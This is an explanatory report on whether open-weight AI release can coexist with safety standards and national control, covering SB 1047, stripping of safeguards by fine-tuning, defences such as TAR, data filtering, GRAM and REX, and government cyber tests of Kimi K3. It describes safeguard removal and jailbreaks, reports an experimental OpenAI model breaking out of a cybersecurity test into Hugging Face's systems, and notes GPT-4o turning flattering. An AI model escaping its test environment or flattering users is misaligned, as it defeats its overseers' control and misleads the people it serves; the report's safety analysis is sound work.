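# Whether open-source AI development can be combined with baseline safety standards and national control

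## What is an open AI model, and which aims are in conflict?

An open AI model is one that its developer publishes so that anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and change it. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic keep the models behind ChatGPT and Claude on servers they control, so users can send requests to the models but cannot download them. The G7 governments described AI openness in 2026 as "an essential contributor to our economies", because it spreads the technology to companies and communities that could not build it themselves. Governments also want capable models to meet minimum safety standards, and they want some control over a technology that their economies increasingly rely on. A country may not be able to achieve all three aims at once.

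Events in the summer of 2026 made the question urgent. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company saw no other way to comply than to switch both off for every customer. Washington lifted the order on 30 June, but Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers had seen it as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model not far behind the best American ones, and promised to give it away. As US officials reportedly considered a ban on Chinese open models, more than 270 organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions.

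### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Much of what the model has learned is stored in the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Training is the expensive part, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

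To run a finished model, a user loads its weights onto suitable chips, along with a program that uses them to calculate an output from an input. The user needs nothing more from the developer. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some published models need specialised hardware, while others fit on a personal device.

Anyone who has a finished model's weights can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning. This usually takes a small set of chosen examples and far less computing than the original training. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who retrains a general-purpose model only on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics, so that it writes songs in his style. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and often put filters around them as well, measures known as safeguards.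 Fine-tuning can undo the refusals. Somebody fine-tuned Meta's Llama into a version named "badLlama" that had no safeguards left. Nobel and colleagues estimate that a dedicated bad actor can remove such safeguards for less than $200.

A derivative model is one made by changing another developer's published weights. Distillation can achieve a similar result without the weights. A developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which requires only the ability to query it. The signatories of Microsoft's letter defend distillation as widely used, but accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more worried. In a reply that Anthropic published days later, he wrote that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier.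 If he is right, competitors can copy some of a model's capabilities from its answers even when its developer keeps the weights private.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source

Developers share models to different degrees. Outsiders cannot use the most restricted models, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. Developers allow progressively more access by offering a model only through an app, letting other companies' software call it over the internet, or letting customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers under the developer's rules. All of these are closed models, because the weights stay with the developer. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, even if the developer does not publish the training data or code.

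The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. Besides the weights, the developer must release the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

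Some open-source advocates hold that nobody can really reproduce or check a model without all of its training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that developers must share what they legally can, but that if they had to publish everything, a model trained on medical records could never qualify as open source, and open-source AI would shrink to a tiny niche.

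Even with that concession, most famous "open" models fall short. When volunteers tried the definition out, Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute AI2 passed. Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, because they lacked required components or came with incompatible legal terms. (These were trial runs and certified nothing.)

Weights alone are enough to run a model, specialise it or strip its safeguards, so for misuse an open-weight model is about as open as a model can be. But rebuilding the model with a different design or training a successor takes more than the weights. Nobel and colleagues observe that no engineer outside Meta could have used the published Llama 2 to make Llama 3. A country that hopes to learn how to build such systems therefore gets much less from open weights than from open source.

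The open-source standard also prevents developers from using licence restrictions as a safety measure, because it requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose. A licence that forbids weapons research, for example, does not meet the standard. Llama 3.2's licence lists forbidden uses, which is one of several reasons Nobel and colleagues refuse to call the model open source. The loss to safety is probably small, because such terms are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese users put Llama to military purposes that its licence expressly prohibited.

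In everyday use, the term "open" is applied more loosely than the definitions allow. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. In the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, he reported that nearly 60% of the models labelled "open" had no licence at all, which leaves users unsure what they may do with them. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) reports that the Initiative's definition "did not gain support" and that people now speak of open-weight models instead. The dispute over the label matters less for safety rules than it might seem, because every open-source model is also open-weight and the difficulties come from the weights.

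### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Nobody can recall published weights. Hugging Face or GitHub can remove a model from its site, which deters casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and share it. The developer also cannot force people who hold the old version to install a fix. By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the June directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company announced the same day that it was removing access for everyone. Moonshot could not remove everyone's access to Kimi K3, whose weights are published, no matter who ordered it to.

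Anyone can alter an open model. Some users remove its safeguards on purpose, but Özcan and colleagues also describe well-meaning users who accidentally weaken a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something harmless, and standard tests often miss the damage. Closed models are vulnerable too. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently make a model that resists every "jailbreak", a trick that gets around its safeguards. But someone attacking a closed model has to use the developer's service, where the developer can notice the attack and fix the weakness, whereas someone with a model's weights can undo the safety training itself, offline and with unlimited attempts. Researchers are trying to build models that withstand such tampering, but they have found it hard to do robustly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

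The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies, because requests to those copies never reach the developer. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and it monitors for attacks so that it can shut them down. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company or the developer's own paid service, and whoever runs those servers can monitor that use. But a user with something to hide and enough hardware can avoid such services.

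Both sides accept these facts. Microsoft's letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and Amodei, whose company did not sign it, says much the same. They disagree about how much harm results. Both also know that customers like open weights for the same properties. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, where the developer cannot see them, and no supplier can switch the model off.

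### Three aims, taken in pairs

Lawful open development means that developers may publish a model's weights and others may download and change them. A baseline safety standard is a minimum set of duties for every model, open or closed, above a certain level of training computation or measured capability. The remaining aim is a country's ability to steer the AI it depends on, which the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* treats as a matter of "agency and choice". National control, the legal power to permit AI, set conditions on it or forbid it, is one part of that ability.

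Companies already set thresholds for themselves. Under Meta's safety framework, the company should not release a model whose risk reaches the level it calls "high". Such frameworks are voluntary and differ between firms. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can therefore freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This is the main argument for a common baseline. The threshold keeps that baseline from applying to every model. Among the ten most popular open-weight text models in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some that were about 400 times the size of others, and it would be odd to impose the same duties on all ten.

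**Open development and safety duties.** Many safety duties depend on the developer keeping control of the model. To have the June order lifted, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols and report malicious activity. Moonshot could promise to cooperate, but it could not report activity on machines it cannot monitor. Open models can still be tested before release, when only the developer has the weights. Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (an alignment risk is that a model pursues ends its makers did not intend).

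Requiring open and closed models to pass the same safety test would treat most models evenly, but it can weigh more heavily on open release. A test protects people only if developers must act when a model fails. The developer of a closed model can add monitoring and tighter filters on its servers, while the developer of an open one has to fix the weights or keep them private. The test for an open model also has to account for what others will do to it through fine-tuning after release. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that national rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and leave open-model development to other countries.

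**Open development and national control.** A government that wants control over open models can forbid its developers to publish them or forbid its residents to use foreign ones. Either ban reduces what people can publish or download, and it may not improve safety much. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, partly because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

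Openness can also support national control, but this depends heavily on the country. The June order worked because Anthropic is an American company with its models on its own servers. The order took effect within hours, although its legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented and notes that the Commerce Department had long held that remote access to software is not an export. The order would not have affected a European ministry running a downloaded model on its own computers. Open weights therefore remove a means of control from the developer's home government and give everyone else some independence, though how much is less clear. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* cautions that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically are swapping one dependency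 for another.

**Safety standards and national control.** A national standard does not bind a developer abroad, and once weights are on the internet, people can download them in countries whose regulators never saw them. A government can try to keep out models that have not met its standard, but this has all the drawbacks of restriction. Developers may also choose to stay away. Llama 4's licence bars use within the EU, which Toscano suggests may be a response to new regulation there.

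The alternative is a common standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing open-weight misuse "a shared international interest", and Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese Communist Party's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible, because it is in China's interest too. But a government that agrees to a common threshold gives up some of its freedom to set its own. It can no longer quietly exempt a national champion, and depending on the terms it may have to admit models it would rather keep out. Governments will also ask whom the terms hurt. Hedlin, who favours mutual standards between the United States and China, argues that if the United States proposed rules for open-weight models but had none capable enough to be covered, the proposal could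 look like a pretext for holding back Chinese industry.

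## Which safety duties can the developer of an open model meet?

AI safety standards usually include duties to test a model before release, publish the results, protect the weights from theft during development and keep safeguards working. After release, the developer may also have to monitor users, report incidents, fix faults and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A developer that publishes its weights can meet some of these duties as well as any other developer, but not those that depend on controlling copies on other people's machines.

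| Duty | Can a willing open developer meet it? | What the developer can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test before release | Yes | Test the model as published, and also as a hostile user might alter it |
| Publish the results | Yes | Issue the same reports as a closed developer |
| Secure the weights during development | Yes, until release | Protect unfinished and unpublished versions |
| Keep safeguards in place | Not reliably | Build protection into the weights and make it costly to remove |
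| Monitor use | Only on its own servers | Watch its own hosted service and count downloads |
| Report incidents | In part | Pass on what it sees and what others tell it |
| Patch faults | In part | Publish a corrected version, which users may ignore |
| Withdraw the model | No | Stop distributing it and ask hosting sites to do the same |

### Duties before release

Any developer can test a model, but the developer of an open model has to act on the results before release. A company with a closed model can still tighten the safeguards later. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall puts this advantage at the centre of the dispute over control.

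An open developer can make up for some of this by releasing in stages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes a strategy in which the developer first gives people partial access, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to publish the weights. During the trial period, the developer can do everything a closed developer can. But anyone planning serious misuse can wait for the weights to be published.

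Developers of open models can publish their test results, but they do so inconsistently. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which does not commit the company to publish one. Mistral had published a framework for moderating inputs but no tests of what its models could do. These gaps reflect a lack of will, and a common standard could close them without restricting openness. Because open models are so hard to monitor after release, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models already encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

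Developers need to secure a model's weights even if they plan to publish them. If someone steals the weights before testing is finished, the developer no longer controls whether they are released. Security also matters when the developer publishes one version of a model and keeps back a more dangerous one, as some of the newest safety research proposes. In that case, the developer must keep the unpublished version secure for as long as it exists.

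### Duties after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that it had become excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the company's open-weight model. OpenAI could not roll back that model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

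Publishing a fix still does some good, because most people who download a model don't want to keep a faulty version. Like withdrawing the model, it doesn't stop a determined person who wants the faulty version from using it.

Monitoring and incident reporting are also partly possible. A developer can monitor its own hosted service and pass on reports from researchers and customers. Download counts roughly show how many people have the model, but not what they do with it. The developer cannot promise a complete record. Casper and colleagues add that open models often go through several rounds of modification and redistribution, in different countries, before they reach the person who uses them. When something goes wrong, it may be hard to establish whose change caused it.

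So the wording of a duty can determine whether an open developer is able to meet it. Such a developer can comply with a rule to report every incident it learns of, but not with a rule to report every incident involving its model.

### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

California's legislators ran into this problem in 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A later version covered only models whose training also cost more than $100 million. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training such a model. Early drafts defined this to include copies and derivatives of the model.

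Open developers objected that they could not shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. Read literally, the duty would have made it illegal to publish the weights of any model the bill covered. Opponents also worried about programmers who build on open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that people would hesitate to build on a program that somebody else might switch off.

Wiener amended the bill in June 2024 so that the shutdown duty applied only to models and derivatives the developer controlled. The developer of an open model could then comply if it could stop its own training run and servers.

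The amendment solved the legal problem but not the safety problem. A closed developer would have needed the ability to stop its model almost everywhere, while downloaded copies of an open model would have kept running. It is hard to see what else Wiener could have done, but any protection against a dangerous open model would have had to come from the bill's other duties, mainly testing and reasonable safeguards before release. Many open developers disliked those duties too, because they required a developer to consider what other people might do with a modified version.

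The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in high-risk settings.

### How easily safeguards come off

If an open developer cannot monitor, patch or withdraw its model, safety depends heavily on whether the built-in safeguards last, and at present they mostly do not. In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested open models after removing their safeguards. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times reprint of the story, the Financial Times used freely available software to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Altered models then responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and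 child exploitation.

The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. He had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that such removal is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company pointed to its framework for withholding models that are too dangerous. Both responses focused on precautions before release, and neither company claimed that its safeguards would survive afterwards.

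*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, a broader sample than a newspaper test of a few models, which might have picked the weakest ones. The study scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and convincing. An attack counted only if it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. For every model, at least one attack scored above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the scores, though by less. These models had at most 8 billion parameters (individual weights), far fewer than the leading open models, but trials on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

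Casper and colleagues accept that someone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. They think the practical aim is to make this sufficiently difficult. A standard that required permanent safeguards would therefore amount to a ban on open release, much like the first version of SB 1047. Developers might be able to meet a standard that required a certain level of resistance to tampering.

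One argument against making safeguards too hard to remove is that they also obstruct people with good reasons to ask. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. This suggests that refusals are a crude way to separate attackers from defenders, although it does not show that safeguards are a mistake.

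### Training weights to resist alteration

The most direct approach is for the developer to prepare the model for an attack before releasing it. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published a method called TAR, short for tamper-attack resistance. During training, the algorithm repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for harmful purposes. It then adjusts the original weights to make the simulated attack less effective, while a second objective is meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The hope is that harmful fine-tuning of the resulting weights will have little effect.

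Later tests of TAR were disappointing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparison, partly because it was expensive to run and partly because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that Tamirisa's team had protected and released. The worst attack on it scored 0.12 lower than the worst attack on the unprotected model, which scored 0.88. That is a real improvement, but few people would choose to use the protected model, because even before any attack it got only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected one. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

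When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two. They also tried six other defences that developers can apply before release, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. Against a much weaker attack, one carefully tuned defence cut the harmfulness score of an attacked Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences of this kind might therefore be worth having against careless or half-hearted tampering, even if they do not stop a serious attacker.

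Papers that propose a defence against hostile fine-tuning often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps (a step is one update of the weights). When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred. A regulator who accepted developers' own figures would think the defences much stronger than the evidence supports.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

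Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the model. An attacker would gain much less from removing the refusals if the model had never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

The team filtered the training data in up to two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist and flagged those containing at least two. This approved more than 90% of documents with little computing. In the two-stage version, a small language model then classified each flagged document as one to keep or discard. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

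The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some with filtering and some without. It tested them on questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of biological knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous, leaving out those that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered ones, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

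More importantly, the filtered models substantially resisted the team's attempts to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, in about 10,000 steps. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing defences applied after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning, which quickly weakened those other defences, did not weaken the filtered models' protection, so ordinary users can adapt such a model without accidentally making it unsafe.

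This is the best evidence so far that an open developer can build in a lasting safeguard, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is so easy to find, the model may not be adding much.

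The experiment also covered only one field, and the models were weak by current standards. The team stopped training them once an unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, far less computing power than a government or a wealthy group could buy. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works as well on a model near the frontier, in part because testing it would require training such a model from scratch, which is very expensive.

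Evidence from a larger model is mixed. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's own researchers found the filtering ineffective. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, and complain that developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the filtering was a serious effort.

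Filtering probably works much better against some dangers than others. A model needs many precise facts to help with a pathogen, and those facts appear in relatively few documents. It needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. When other teams filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could make a model "naive", so that it fails to notice malicious use. Filtering is harder still for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

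### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering also has the drawback that nobody gets the knowledge. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from the public, and the developer would have to train two models to serve both. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tried to get the same result from one training run in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Most of the team work at AE Studio, a technology company, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

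Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, the algorithm always updates the virology module and only sometimes updates the general weights, so most of what is specific to virology should end up in the module. When the text is general, the algorithm updates the general weights, and occasionally switches on a module at random so that the model learns to work with or without it. In symbols, the output of a layer is

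h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the general part and each other E is a module. Each m is 1 if the module is present and 0 if it is not. After training, the developer can delete any of the modules. With four sensitive subjects, this gives 16 different models from one training run.

The team tested versions with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The most detailed experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They scored a model on each subject by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means the model matched the ordinary model at the end of training, and 0.5 means it matched the ordinary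 model at the halfway point. Deleting a module lowered the score on its subject about as much as filtering out the data would have, and left the other scores nearly unchanged.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were poor, as they will be for any real developer. When the team removed the labels from half of the training data, filtering left a score of 0.85 on the subjects it was supposed to remove, because the unlabelled documents stayed in the training data. With GRAM the score was 0.60, probably because once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology documents.

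A developer could delete the sensitive modules, release the rest openly and offer the complete model to approved users on its own servers. In Anthropic's published reply to Microsoft's letter, Amodei mentioned this research as a promising way to make open models safer.

GRAM is still far from something a regulator could require. Roland and colleagues tested whether an attacker could restore a deleted subject, and GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did. But the test used only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues describe this as a limited adversary and expect that a larger effort would partly restore the subject. They don't yet know how well the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They also measured how well the models predict text, not how well they help someone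 with a task.

The gap between a model with a module and the same model without it widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues caution that this result is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Larger models were still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. A regulator presumably cares about how much help a model can give, so a percentage reduction would not be enough. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure that it ever will.

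GRAM has to be built in from the start of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory tried something similar on existing models. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. They added eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer and trained the model so that hazardous knowledge moved into them. They then deleted the new experts and applied a light round of "unlearning", which is further training that scrambles how the model handles any remaining hazardous material.

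Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, went from 83% to 32% on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing would get 25%. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 82% to 77%, mostly because of biology and health questions. After the team gave it 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, its WMDP-Bio score rose only to 43%, while a version protected with the best rival method went back up to 78%.

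However, in that comparison the new experts were still attached during the further training, and the team deleted them afterwards. Only the developer can do this, because somebody who downloads the published model doesn't have the deleted experts. Anything that model relearns stays in it. Jin and colleagues tested this case too, and the score rose from 32% to 63%, about 60% of the way back to the original. It rose even though they had removed the life-science material from the training data and were not trying to recover the knowledge. Two other models behaved similarly. The rebound was smaller in cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5 rose from 28% to 36%, compared with 58% for the original model.

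REX may therefore be useful to a developer that wants to keep improving a model before publishing it, but the evidence that it protects the model afterwards is weak. Harmless fine-tuning did not affect the filtered models, and this contrast with REX suggests that keeping knowledge out is much easier than removing it later. If so, a developer that wants a lasting safeguard has to plan for it before training begins, and a standard that applies only to the finished model would be too late to require this.

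### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can't count on its safeguards lasting, so it can test how dangerous the model would be without them. Before release, it modifies the model as a capable attacker would, measures how dangerous the result is, and then decides whether to publish. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, after delaying the release in July for more safety testing.

OpenAI's researchers removed the model's tendency to refuse and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity, they had it practise on hacking competitions. Even then, it did less well than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. It might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from open models. OpenAI concluded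 that the release would not substantially increase the risk, and released the model in August.

This approach has the great advantage that it doesn't depend on safeguards. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since, and OpenAI had in effect already assumed this would happen. The fine-tuning doesn't have to be very expensive either. O'Brien's team needed only two chips for their longest attack, although a model the size of gpt-oss requires more, and experts are needed to judge whether the results are dangerous.

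A worst-case test can underestimate a model's danger if the testers don't try hard enough. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks give only a lower bound on the worst that a model might do. Testers can also overestimate the danger. When Hossain and colleagues tuned an attack purely to make one Qwen model comply with harmful requests, its score on the general knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. The altered model would agree to harmful requests but probably couldn't help much with them. Testers therefore have to measure what the altered model can do as well as what it will agree to do.

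The test's results also go out of date quickly. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that runs code and works on its own. That software keeps improving after the weights are public. An open developer can repeat its tests, but can do little more than warn people about what it finds. It would be sensible to leave a margin for such improvements when deciding whether a model passes, though nobody seems to have a good way to work out how large it should be.

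In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against the other models available at the time, using its own framework and without external oversight. They call this a moving target. Each developer can honestly find that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, yet after enough releases the total increase may be large. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests, and the next developer could then compare its model with those too.

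## How much danger does open release add?

OpenAI defended the release of gpt-oss partly by comparing it with models that people could already download. A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If a model explains how to pick a lock no better than a search engine does, publishing it adds almost nothing to the risk of burglary. Much of the disagreement over open models is about what to compare them with.

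### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published a report, ordered by President Biden, on open-weight models. In its *Background* chapter, a risk counts as marginal only if it is greater for powerful open models than for powerful closed ones, is greater than the risk from weaker models and other technology such as search engines, and comes from future releases, adding to the risk from models already published.

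NTIA adopted this approach to keep the government from restricting open models more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Most of the organisations that commented, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, agreed. The agency added that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

In its *Recommendations*, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for the time being. It had too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and a ban would have made more evidence harder to gather. It wanted the government to choose measurable indicators for each risk, set thresholds in advance and prepare responses, which could include stopping developers from publishing certain model weights. It also admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor and respond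 to many of the risks.

NTIA recognised that this approach has a timing problem. Most research is on models that are already released, so the evidence for restricting a model may come only after its weights are public. The agency's partial solution was to monitor the best closed models, because their abilities are a good indication of what open models will be able to do later.

The added danger also changes as models improve. NTIA reported in its *Public Safety* chapter that no existing model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. In cybersecurity, it thought that open models might add most to phishing and similar tricks in the near term, and noted that attackers could already get hacking tools for free. These conclusions hold only while models add little to what the web and free tools offer, so a model that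 can carry out a whole attack by itself needs a fresh assessment.

Comparing each model with those already available also means that the baseline shifts as new models are released, a problem Özcan and colleagues complained of. Ten releases that each increased the danger by 10% would together make it about 2.6 times as great, although none of the ten would look alarming on its own. Marginal risk is useful for checking that a rule doesn't single out open models unfairly, but a government can't use it to decide how much total danger to accept.

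### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American governments' testing bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Governments therefore had some idea of the model's hacking ability, but only a few days before anyone could download it.

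One of the tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit, code that uses a flaw to attack a system. The early stages include crashing the program. Later the model has to read and write memory that should be off limits, and finally be able to run any code on the target, which is the most serious outcome.

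Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of cyberattack ability. The best earlier open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

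The other test, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

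A success rate of one in ten understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But repeated attempts on a real network would also give its owners more chances to notice. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it. The testers also gave the model its initial access. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it access and instructs it to attack.

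Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks, so users' ability to remove safeguards from open models makes little difference to its cybersecurity risk.

For this comparison, the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do. That is sensible for measuring capability, but it makes closed models look more useful to criminals than they are. The public versions have these safeguards, and an attacker who has to get past them to use a leading American model may find Kimi K3 more useful, even though it is less capable.

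The other caveat is that Kimi K3's overall cyber score, which the testers used to compare it with other models over time, rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks in more areas of hacking. The way Moonshot hosted the model meant the testers could run only some of their evaluations. ExploitBench's 41 flaws, all in one piece of software, are a small sample, so the margin of error is wide. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes both caveats but still concludes that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks is real and narrowing.

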